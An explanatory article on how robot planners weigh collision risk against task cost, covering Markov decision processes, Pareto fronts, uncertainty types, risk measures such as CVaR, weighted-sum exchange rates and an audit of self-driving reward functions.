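# How robots trade safety against task performance under uncertain outcomes, and how the trade-off is shown and checked

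## Robot decisions when outcomes are uncertain

Decision-making under uncertainty is a field of robotics and artificial intelligence that studies how a machine should act when it cannot predict exactly what its actions will do. Most mobile robots face this problem because the result of a command to the wheels or arm depends on the floor, the sensors and people walking past. Some possible results hurt people, so choosing an action also means choosing a chance of harm. The action with the lower chance of harm is often slower or uses more energy. The time, energy and other resources a robot uses on a job are called the task cost, which does not include any harm the robot does.

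### Why the same action can end differently

Wheel slip is one source of uncertainty in how a robot will move. In *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) drove a 40-kilogram robot back and forth at top speed over five surfaces and measured how long its body lagged behind its wheels. The median lag was about 0.03 seconds on carpet and about 0.35 seconds on concrete smeared with body wash and baby oil, where it also varied more between runs. The timing of the reversals differed slightly between surfaces, so the lags are a poor ranking of floors by friction, but timing is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference between carpet and soapy concrete. A planner could allow for slip if it had each floor's friction in advance, but it rarely does, and friction changes with cleaning and spills.

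Sensors can also be wrong. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship Technologies, which runs the robot, attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Two days after the crash, the police had not yet established what happened. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction during its investigation, which presumably made some deliveries slower.

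*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) compares two planners that sample many candidate paths through a crowd and favour those that score best. The baseline planner chose paths that avoided pedestrians' current positions, and pedestrians then walked into those paths. The other planner predicted where people would be, turned aside early, took a longer path and had no collisions in 300 trials. At high crowd densities, the baseline's paths looked misleadingly short because collisions ended many of its trips early. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which a robot gives too much weight to predicted risk and stands still until the crowd clears.

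A planner can turn such predictions into a number. In *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025), the planner takes the spread of places where each pedestrian might be and adds up the probability that falls inside a circle around the robot's planned position. With $p_i$ as the result for pedestrian $i$, the chance of hitting at least one person at that moment is

$$1-\prod_i (1-p_i).$$

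Three pedestrians at 0.01 each give 0.0297. The formula treats the pedestrians as independent, which is doubtful for a family walking together.

Caution can slow a robot down. Mandve and Kant (2026), in *Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots*, measured how much safety a small two-wheeled robot lost as it drove faster. In 539 usable trials, the robot drove towards a virtual line on a tiled floor and then braked or turned, using one of five fixed manoeuvres. It stayed clear of the line about 82% of the time at a commanded 45 cm/s, 68% at 55 cm/s and 48% at 65 cm/s. The average minimum clearance fell from 3.5 cm at the lowest speed to 0.5 cm at the highest. The scatter in clearance grew from 0.88 cm to 1.42 cm, so the robot was also less predictable at higher speed.

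Elementary mechanics explains part of this. A robot moving at speed $v$, with reaction delay $\tau$ and constant deceleration $a$, needs a distance of $v\tau + v^2/2a$ to stop, and the second term quadruples when the speed doubles. The percentages are for one robot on one floor, with no moving obstacles and no detection delay. The direction of the effect should carry over to other robots, but someone still has to choose the speed.

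### The Markov decision process

The standard way to write such a problem down is a Markov decision process (MDP): a model of states, actions, outcome probabilities and costs, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. As a tuple it is

$$M=(S,\; s_0,\; A,\; P,\; C).$$

$S$ is the set of states, where a state describes everything relevant to what can happen next, such as the robot's location. $s_0$ is the starting state and $A$ is the set of actions. The outcome probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$, and $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking that action there. Definitions vary a little. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward to maximise in place of a cost, and *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) attaches labels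 such as "goal" and "hazard" to the states.

A policy is a rule that says which action the robot takes in each situation. The simplest kind, $\pi: S\to A$, fixes one action per state; others take account of the path so far, or choose at random with set probabilities. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the expected task cost from each state follows from the costs of its successors:

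$$V_\pi(s)=C(s,\pi(s))+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V_\pi(s'),$$

with $V_\pi=0$ once the task is over. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot on a small grid whose "east" action moves it with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.4. If each attempt costs one step and the robot keeps trying, the expected cost of getting one square east satisfies $V=1+0.4V$, so $V\approx1.67$ steps.

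The probability of harm obeys the same equation without the cost term. Call it $H_\pi(s)$, set it to 1 in any harmful state and to 0 once the robot has finished safely, and

$$H_\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,H_\pi(s').$$

So every policy comes with at least two numbers, and the policy with the best $V$ need not have the best $H$.

This all assumes that the robot knows which state it is in. Often it doesn't, and the model then becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the robot receives only observations and keeps a probability for each state it might be in. Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider a version of their grid where two squares look identical to the robot. A policy that always takes the same action on the same observation has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A policy with some memory can do so by trying to move east twice, which makes it more likely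 that the robot has reached the right square, before turning south.

### Three routes

Take a delivery robot with three routes from its depot to a customer. The numbers are illustrative.

| Route | Time per trip | Chance of collision per trip | Expected collisions in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 minutes | 0.05 | 50 |
| B | 7 minutes | 0.03 | 30 |
| C | 10 minutes | 0.002 | 2 |

This example can be written as an MDP with only three states: at the depot, delivered, and collided. The actions are the three routes. Choosing A takes 4 minutes and leads to "collided" with probability 0.05 and to "delivered" with probability 0.95. The other two routes work the same way. The last column shows the average number of collisions in 1,000 trips, which is the chance of a collision per trip multiplied by 1,000. The actual number will vary. If trips are independent, a robot on route C has about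 a 14% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a collision.

Comparing routes on several objectives at once requires dominance, which *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues, 2024) defines for lists of costs. A list $x$ dominates a list $y$ if $x_i\le y_i$ for every entry $i$ and $x_i<y_i$ for at least one.

No route in the table dominates another, because from A to C the routes get slower but less likely to end in a collision. B would dominate a fourth route that took 8 minutes and had a 0.04 chance of collision, because B is both faster and less likely to end in a collision. Someone who cared only about time and collisions would have no reason to use that fourth route.

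The Pareto front is the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. If the three routes are the only options, all three are on the front. Inspection is enough to find the front among three options, but a realistic MDP can have too many policies to list, so finding its front takes dedicated algorithms. Robots already run such algorithms. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes a project that put mobile robots in offices and care homes, where the control software repeatedly solved problems with several objectives as the map changed.

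Measured Pareto fronts are less certain than they appear in the table. Mandve and Kant compared their five manoeuvres on the reaction distance each needed and on the mismatch between wheel and body motion. Two manoeuvres were nondominated at the lowest speed and four at the highest, but the error bars overlapped too much to say firmly which manoeuvres were on the front.

The front rules out bad options but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to choose. Going from A to B adds three minutes per trip and avoids 20 expected collisions in 1,000 trips. Going from B to C adds another three minutes and avoids a further 28. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on what a collision does to people and how urgent the parcel is. Amorese and colleagues describe a similar choice for a robot that can put washed dishes quickly on a high rack, where a fragile jar might fall, or dry them slowly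 near the floor. A busy restaurant might prefer the high rack, while a quiet one might prefer the slower option. The use of collision probability to measure risk is also open to argument, since other measures include the severity of collisions or cover only the worst outcomes.

### Requirements in temporal logic

A cost per action is a poor way to express requirements on a robot about the order of events or about what must never happen. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements over time. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"), which combine with ordinary symbols such as ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and"). A safety requirement for the delivery robot is "never collide", or $\mathrm{G}\,\neg\mathit{collision}$. A task requirement is "collect the parcel, then deliver it", or $\mathrm{F}(\mathit{collect}\wedge \mathrm{F}\,\mathit{deliver})$, the same form that Amorese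 and colleagues use for washing dishes and then drying them. The nesting specifies the order, whereas $(\mathrm{F}\,\mathit{collect})\wedge(\mathrm{F}\,\mathit{deliver})$ would allow the two events in either order. In an MDP, each policy satisfies a formula with some probability. For example, "never collide" holds with probability 0.95 on route A, 0.97 on B and 0.998 on C. A planner can also compute the best achievable probability. The query $\mathrm{P}_{\max=?}[\neg\mathit{hazard}\;\mathrm{U}\;\mathit{goal}]$ from Kwiatkowska and colleagues gives the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal without meeting the hazard first.

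### Random outcomes, unknown probabilities, unseen states

The discussion so far has assumed that the 0.05 probability of a collision on route A is correct. Even if it is exactly right, nobody can say whether the next trip will end in a collision. This ordinary randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a car that repeatedly accelerates under the same force but never reaches quite the same speed. The outcome probabilities of an MDP describe this kind of uncertainty.

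The estimated collision probability of 0.05 for route A may also be wrong. Badings and colleagues contrast the car's speed, which varies, with its mass, which is fixed but which an engineer might know only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. Weighing the car would reduce that uncertainty. Uncertainty that more information can reduce is called epistemic, and probabilities estimated from data always carry some. Five collisions in 100 test trips on route A would suggest a rate of 0.05, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.11. If it were 0.02 and route B's were still 0.03, route A would be both faster and safer, and B would no longer be on the Pareto front. Suilen and colleagues survey one remedy, the robust MDP, which replaces each single probability with a set of possible ones. The robot then follows the policy that performs best under the worst case in that set.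 This protects against bad estimates but can make the robot more cautious than it needs to be.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out that the line between these two is partly the modeller's choice. Slip is random in a model that treats every surface as just "floor", but much less random for a robot that can identify the surface it is on. Komarraju and colleagues used the slip signal to distinguish their five surfaces with 97% balanced accuracy.

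A more serious problem is that the model may leave out some states altogether. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) calls this ontological uncertainty and explains it with an astronomer whose model has two planets. More observations make the estimated orbits more precise, until the planets move in a way that only a third planet could explain. In Tallinn the injured were passengers inside a bus. A model whose only harmful state was "robot strikes pedestrian" would have left them out, however accurate its probabilities were. Gansch and Adee hold that this uncertainty never goes away entirely for a machine working in an open environment. Test trips can reveal missing states but can't show that the model is complete.

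It is seldom possible to identify the cause of a single failure from the failure alone. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable, or the motion late.

### Choosing, showing and checking

Suppose the delivery robot takes route B. Someone may have set its planner to minimize the chance of collision within an eight-minute limit. Route C is then too slow and route A is riskier than B, so the planner picks B. This explains how the robot chooses, which depends on its models and algorithms.

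The operator, who assigns the task and supervises the robot, sees only a robot turning left. The operator cannot tell from the turn that route C existed, or that extending the limit by two minutes would have cut the expected collisions over 1,000 trips from 30 to 2. Showing people what the robot chose and what it gave up is a separate problem, which even a perfect planner does not solve.

The stated risk of 0.03 may also be wrong. The planner used this figure and a screen may show it, but neither step tests whether it is accurate. Gao and colleagues describe safety as "keeping risks within stated limits", but a robot can meet those limits in its planner's calculations and still exceed them on the pavement. Checking the stated risk therefore requires evidence from outside the plan, such as test trips, incident records and a search for whatever the model omitted.

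## Choosing the number that stands for risk

So far, each of the three routes has had one safety figure, the chance of a collision per trip. A scraped bin and a broken leg count equally in that figure. Other figures can rank the same routes differently. A risk measure, or risk metric, is a rule that turns all of a plan's possible outcomes and their probabilities into one number.

### Probability, number and severity of harmful events

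The probability of any harm during a task is the easiest figure to explain to an operator. For several independent obstacles, it is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the chance of hitting obstacle $i$. This is the same formula as for pedestrians in a crowd. The probability does not reflect how severe the harm is, and a trip with three collisions counts the same as a trip with one.

The expected number of harmful events is $\sum_i p_i$, which counts every collision and doesn't require independence. It can exceed 1. Over 100 trips on route A it is 5, while the probability of at least one collision is 0.994. Steppich and Gerdts (2026) compared several measures for planning a vehicle's path among moving obstacles in *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* and chose this one. Risks from different obstacles add up, whereas the product in the first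 formula causes numerical trouble on long trajectories. The sum still ignores severity. It also ignores clustering, so ten collisions on one day count the same as one on each of ten days.

Expected severity, $\sum_i p_i h_i$, multiplies the probability $p_i$ of each event by its harm $h_i$ and adds the results. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) estimates harm from each party's sudden change in speed in a collision, which depends on the other party's share of the combined mass. When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian takes about 95% of the change. Expected severity does not reflect how harm is spread across outcomes, so a 0.1 chance of a bruise scored at 1 counts the same as a 0.0001 chance of a death scored at 1,000.

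### Value at risk, CVaR and the worst case

Suppose a collision causes 60 minutes of downtime for the delivery robot, and let the loss $Z$ be the trip time plus any downtime. Route A then loses 4 minutes with probability 0.95 and 64 minutes with probability 0.05. The mean losses are 7.0, 8.8 and 10.12 minutes for A, B and C, so A ranks best by this measure. The mean doesn't distinguish a steady small loss from a rare large one with the same average.

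Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that the robot exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z>z)\le\alpha\}.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, often written "at 95%", route A has a value at risk of 4 minutes, because exactly 5% of trips lose more than that. Value at risk does not depend on the size of losses beyond its threshold, so the figure leaves out the collision and would still be 4 minutes if a collision lost 60,000 minutes. If A's collision probability were 0.051, however, value at risk would jump to 64 minutes.

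Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, give the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_w\left\{w+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-w,0)]\right\}.$$

For these routes, the best $w$ is the ordinary trip time, so Route B gives $7+(0.03\times60)/0.05=43$ minutes. This is the average of its worst 5% of trips, which are the 3% that end in a collision and take 67 minutes, and another 2% that take 7 minutes.

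| Measure | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of collision | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.002 | C |
| Mean loss, minutes | 7.0 | 8.8 | 10.12 | A |
| Value at risk at 95%, minutes | 4 | 7 | 10 | A |
| CVaR, worst 5%, minutes | 64 | 43 | 12.4 | C |
| Worst case, minutes | 64 | 67 | 70 | A |

CVaR reverses the ranking that the mean gives because it puts more weight on collisions. In this example, CVaR over the worst 5% equals the mean loss with every collision made 20 times as likely. B's collision probability rises from 0.03 to 0.6, so its CVaR is again $7+0.6\times60=43$.

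Ranking routes by their worst case leaves out probability. Every route can end in a collision, so the shortest trip ranks best, even though it is the most likely to end in one. Ranking by CVaR gives the same result if the tail is thin enough. Route C has the lowest CVaR for tail fractions between about 0.2% and 48%, and route A has the lowest outside that range. CVaR also does not reflect outcomes outside the chosen tail, so the choice of 5% needs to be justified.

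### Tail risk in recent planners

Planners from 2025 and 2026 mostly use CVaR, either as a penalty or as a limit. *RCSP* (2026) simulates each velocity command against many sampled futures and scores it by average progress minus a weighted CVaR of near misses. *DR2-MPPI* (2026) measures the CVaR of lost clearance to obstacles and adds a penalty only when that CVaR passes a threshold. *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka, 2026) reports cutting risk for planetary rovers by more than about 97% in simulation and hardware experiments. The paper measures risk by CVaR, so this does not necessarily mean 97% fewer accidents.

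Pariente and Indelman built a test in which the mean does not reflect the risk. In a simulated chase, each step in a danger zone earns 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1. The expected value is zero, so a planner that uses the mean is not penalized for entering it. One such planner spent 4.03 steps per episode in the zone, and the same planner with CVaR applied to each step's cost spent 0.04.

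CVaR did less well in Pariente and Indelman's pushing task, where the robot had to push an object past an obstacle. The CVaR versions of two planners reduced collisions by roughly 40%, but the share of episodes that reached the goal fell from 68% to 27% with one planner and from 64% to 33% with the other. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the strict tail fraction of 10%, and say that with intermediate values the robot would complete more tasks but collide more often.

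Caution doesn't always reduce task performance. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) simulated an arm inserting a box into a narrow slot whose position it knew only roughly. When they tightened the CVaR limit from the worst 50% of outcomes to the worst 5%, success rose from 55% to 82% and the share of trials with unwanted contact fell from 27% to zero. Each setting had only 11 trials, though, so the true contact rate under the stricter limit could still be above 20%. The controller also used just 16 samples of the slot's position, so its "worst 5%" was the single worst sample.

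Even outside toy examples, the risk measure can determine which plan a robot picks. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranked possible trajectories for an automated vehicle by expected value, worst case, value at risk and CVaR, and found that no trajectory was best under all four.

### Six axioms for a sensible measure

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, tried to narrow the choice by asking what any reasonable measure must satisfy. They imagine an agency that demands a deposit from a robot's owner to cover whatever the robot might cost. The deposit $\rho(Z)$ is the risk, and all costs are in money. They propose six axioms, adapted from finance:

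1. **Monotonicity.** If $Z\le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$. A robot car that costs less than another in both sun and rain needs no larger deposit.
2. **Translation invariance.** $\rho(Z+c)=\rho(Z)+c$. A fixed toll of €5 on a delivery raises the deposit by €5.
3. **Positive homogeneity.** $\rho(\beta Z)=\beta\rho(Z)$ for $\beta\ge0$. Pricing a robot's repairs in cents instead of euros multiplies the deposit by 100.
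4. **Subadditivity.** $\rho(Z+Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$. Two delivery robots together need no more than their two separate deposits, since one may do well when the other crashes.
5. **Comonotone additivity.** If two costs always rise and fall together, $\rho(Z+Z')=\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$. Two robots that slip on the same wet days earn no discount.
6. **Law invariance.** Costs with the same distribution carry the same risk. A robot that fails on a random half of days needs the same deposit whichever half it is.

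Value at risk breaks the fourth axiom. On route A, one robot has a value at risk of 4 minutes, so the axiom requires a value of 8 minutes or less for two robots. But two independent robots have a 0.0975 chance of at least one collision, which is above 5%, so their joint value at risk is 68 minutes. CVaR satisfies the axiom in this example because it is 64 minutes for each robot and 71 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 128.

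Another popular measure, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, breaks the first axiom. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and one that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first is never worse. But its costs vary more, so mean plus variance scores it at 3.75 against 3.4375 and picks the second. (Their table credits this measure with law invariance only. It also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant leaves the variance alone.)

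The measures that satisfy all six axioms are the distortion risk metrics. Each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions,

$$\rho(Z)=\int_0^1 \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\,\nu(d\alpha),$$

where the weights $\nu$ sum to 1. The mean, CVaR and the worst case all belong to the family. A planner can also apply these metrics to doubt about its own model. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did so by averaging over random outcomes as usual but weighting the less favourable models more heavily.

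The axioms rule out some measures but don't settle which of the rest to use. The mean, the worst case and CVaR over the worst 5% all satisfy the six axioms, but a robot using either of the first two would take route A, while one using CVaR would take route C. Majumdar and Pavone leave open how to pick a metric within the family, and suggest learning one from how people judge risk in the application. They also doubt that the fourth and fifth axioms suit low-level control. A humanoid's controller might penalise both torso tilt and gaze drift, but the robot can't perform keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze steady as separate tasks, so it is unclear what their separate risks would mean. The case for the axioms also depends heavily on the premise that every cost has a price.

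### Per step, per trip or per year

A risk figure can't be interpreted without the period it covers. Route C's collision probability of 0.002 is per trip, so a robot that made 3,000 such trips a year would have six expected collisions and a 99.8% chance of at least one. A second robot would have about a 0.058 chance of a collision over a ten-minute trip if its risk were given as 0.001 per ten seconds of driving and the intervals were independent, even though 0.001 is half of Route C's figure.

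Converting between periods requires an assumption about how the events depend on each other. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, show that the usual assumption, independence, can fail badly. Suppose a planner checks points along a path, finds a 0.01 chance of collision at each and treats the points as independent. Ten points give a total of 0.096, 100 give 0.63 and 1,000 give more than 0.999, although the path is the same each time. Independence is reasonable for falling rocks, since a new one can strike at any moment, but wrong for a pillar whose position is fixed but uncertain, where the right figure is the chance that the pillar stands anywhere in the strip the robot sweeps. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) reduces this sensitivity to the time step by counting only the probability that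 a new collision begins during each interval.

A guarantee over a short period can also sound stronger than it is. In the box-insertion study, a CVaR limit at the 90% level guarantees at least a 0.9 probability of staying safe over a planning horizon of 0.6 seconds, provided the solution is exact. The controller makes a new plan every 0.05 seconds of simulated time. Enwerem and colleagues bound the probability that all of $T$ successive plans are safe from below by $1-T(1-0.9)$, which reaches zero at $T=10$, or after half a second of motion. The true probability may be much higher, since successive plans overlap, but the bound no longer guarantees that it is above zero.

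### Plans that reverse midway

A robot that recalculates its risk while carrying out a plan may abandon the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time consistent if the rest of it is still optimal at every stage, given what has happened so far. Minimising the mean or the worst case has this property, but minimising the CVaR of the total loss with the same tail fraction at every stage does not.

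Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example using rewards, where higher is better and CVaR averages the worst 10% of outcomes. With probability 0.9 the task ends early with a reward of 2. Otherwise the agent can either stop for a certain 0 or take a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are all those that can follow this choice, so the gamble scores $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-2)=0.7$ and the agent plans to take it. When the agent reaches the choice, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes is just the −2, so it stops instead. If a robot does this, the risk figure its operator saw at departure describes a plan the robot won't follow.

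One remedy is to commit to the risk assessment made at the start. In the example, the agent then judges the gamble by its average and goes through with it. The drawback is that two robots in the same place with the same settings can act differently because they started from different places.

The other remedy is to nest the measure, applying it one step at a time to the next step's assessed risk:

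$$\rho_0\big(Z_1+\rho_1(Z_2+\rho_2(Z_3+\dots))\big).$$

Nesting a risk measure, by applying it again at each step, is time consistent. Majumdar and Pavone recommend doing this with a distortion metric at each step, though they concede that the result is hard to interpret. Nesting can also be extremely cautious, because each step takes the worst part of what is already a worst part. In a variant of Gagne and Dayan's example, an agent using nested CVaR accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 that initially has a one in 10,000 probability.

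Nested CVaR also does not reliably reduce actual harm. In Pariente and Indelman's pushing task, it lowered collisions from 2.79 to 2.18 per episode with one planner but raised them from 2.83 to 3.60 with the other. *Depth or Description?* (2026), which studies when a planner should gather information, explains one way this can happen. A test that could return a bad result spreads out the planner's estimates, and nested CVaR penalises that spread. A mildly cautious planner therefore tests less and acts without protection.

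### Injury and downtime on one scale

All the losses above depend on counting a collision as 60 minutes, which is reasonable for a robot waiting for repair. If a collision counted as 200 minutes, the mean losses would be 14, 13 and 10.4 minutes, and route C would be the best choice by the mean as well as by CVaR. The number of minutes assigned to a collision can therefore matter as much as the choice between mean and CVaR. Repair logs can't be used to work out how many minutes an injury should count as, and if an injury is counted in minutes at all, a large enough time saving will always outweigh it.

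A single scale also doesn't show who bears each loss, such as downtime for the robot's owner or injury to a passer-by. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps two numbers for each encounter, one for the risk to the vehicle's own side and one for the risk it imposes on the other party. A planner can then treat a risk the owner chose differently from one a pedestrian didn't choose.

*Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026) starts from Kaplan and Garrick's fuller description of risk (1981), a list of hazardous events with the probability and consequences of each. For route A, the list would have separate entries for a scraped bin and a broken ankle. But a robot can't choose a route from the list alone, and the paper's algorithm minimises a single cost that combines a path's length with its probability of a hazardous event.

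## Weighting harm against the task, or ranking it first

A planner that adds a path's length to its probability of harm uses a weighted sum. The main alternative is to rank harm above the task, so that no saving in time can make up for extra harm.

### Every weight is an exchange rate

For the delivery robot, let $T$ be a route's time in minutes, $p$ its chance of a collision and $\lambda$ the weight on harm. The planner picks the route with the lowest

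$$J=T+\lambda p.$$

The sum makes sense only if $\lambda$ is in minutes per collision. The weight is therefore an exchange rate that sets how much extra time the robot will take to avoid one expected collision. Going from A to C adds 6 minutes per trip and removes 0.048 expected collisions, or $6/0.048=125$ minutes for each collision avoided. The robot takes A if the weight is below 125 and C if it is above. At exactly 125, the routes tie.

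| Weight, minutes per collision | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 10.12 | A |
| 110 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 10.22 | A |
| 125 | 10.25 | 10.75 | 10.25 | A and C |
| 140 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 10.28 | C |
| 200 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 10.4 | C |

The row for 60 repeats the mean losses from the earlier calculation, because an hour of downtime per collision is a weight of 60. CVaR over the worst 5% counted every collision 20 times, so it gave these routes the same scores as a weight of 1,200. Changing the risk measure therefore changed how heavily collisions counted against the task, although nobody had stated a weight.

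A planner with no explicit weight can still have an implied one. A robot that always takes A when C is open behaves as if avoiding a collision were worth less than 125 minutes.

### Why no weight selects route B

Route B never has the lowest cost in the table, and no other value of the weight $\lambda$ would change that, because B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above $3/0.02=150$ and beats C only if $\lambda$ is below $3/0.028\approx107$.

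The reason is visible on a graph with collision probability on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, where better routes lie towards the lower left. All points with the same $J$ lie on a straight line with slope $-\lambda$. Minimising $J$ means sliding this line as far towards the lower left as it can go while still touching a route. The straight line from A to C passes through 6.5 minutes at a collision probability of 0.03. Route B takes 7 minutes at that probability, so it lies above the line from A to C, and the sliding line always passes B while A or C is still ahead.

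A front is convex if it bulges towards the lower left, so that no route on it lies above the straight line between two others. A weighted sum can select every route on a convex front, but it can't select a route that lies above such a line. If B took 6 minutes instead of 7, it would no longer lie above the line, and the weighted sum would select it at any weight between 100 and about 143.

The robot can also reach the 6.5-minute point by choosing at random between A and C. Taking C on 5 trips in 12 and A on the other 7 gives a collision probability of 0.03 and an average time of 6.5 minutes. On average this mixture dominates B, although no single route does. It may still be a poor substitute for B if a customer needs every parcel within eight minutes, because 5 trips in 12 would be late, whereas B is always on time unless it ends in a collision. An operator who saw all three routes before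 choosing might well pick B, which a weighted sum would never select.

### Changing the units changes the weight

If an engineer converts trip times from minutes to seconds but leaves the weight at 200, the costs of A, B and C become 250, 426 and 600.4, and the robot switches from C to A. The exchange rate has fallen from 200 minutes per collision to 200 seconds. Changing the length of a time step has a similar effect. A penalty of 0.1 per step penalizes each second of delay four times as heavily with 100-millisecond steps as with 400-millisecond steps.

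Rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 still leaves an exchange rate between their units. Dividing each route's time by the longest time, 10 minutes, and its collision probability by the highest, 0.05, gives equally weighted scores of 1.4 for A, 1.3 for B and 1.04 for C, so C wins with the lowest score. The exchange rate is $10/0.05=200$ minutes per collision. Adding a fourth route that nobody would take, with a time of 10 minutes and a 0.2 chance of collision, lowers the rate to $10/0.2=50$. This reverses the choice between A and C, and A wins with 0.65 against 1.01. Fixed maxima, such as a robot's top speed, prevent this reversal, but they still help set the rate.

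### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, scoring each step with a reward. The return is the total reward over a whole drive. A reward that adds points for progress and subtracts points for collisions is a weighted sum with the sign reversed, so it also contains an exchange rate.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, worked out how much danger such rewards permit. They surveyed 19 papers and examined 10 closely. Only one of the 10 described its learning problem thoroughly, so they got the missing details for the other nine by writing to their authors. They could test nine of the 10 reward functions, but not the tenth, because a collision appeared to be impossible in its task.

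The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. The one published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre, so half of a one-kilometre trip adds 500 points. Total collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points and leaving the lane subtracts 2. With a small bonus for speed, the crash scores 501 and the parked car scores 0. One of the seven came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by real-world standards. The returns also depend on assumed trip lengths and speeds, but those assumptions would have to be far off to reverse a gap of 500 points.

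The second test asks how safe a driver has to be before driving scores better than staying parked. Suppose a car completes a trip with probability $q$ and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and parking have the same expected return when

$$G_{\text{idle}}=q\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

which gives

$$q=\frac{G_{\text{idle}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

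At this indifference point, the car completes $q/(1-q)$ trips for every crash and covers another half trip before the crash itself. If a trip has length $d$, the distance per collision is

$$D=\left(\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac12\right)d.$$

A car that drives further than $D$ between collisions scores better than a parked one.

One of the two rewards that passed the first test is for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 points for every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for arriving, so a collision loses as many points as 200 seconds of delay. A four-second crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit scores −1. This gives $q=9.1/10.9\approx0.835$, or about five successful crossings per crash. At about 20 metres per crossing, that is 0.11 km per collision.

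The other reward that passed was stricter, at 1.02 km per collision. (The article prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The 1.02 km follows from the full value, about −2,342.)

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with estimates for US drivers, based on police-recorded collisions. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16–17-year-old would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. Police records miss many minor scrapes, which makes the human drivers look safer than they are, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

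The weights mostly came from trial and error. Eight research groups described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. A weight chosen this way reflects what helped one learning algorithm in one simulator, and may have little to do with how bad a collision is.

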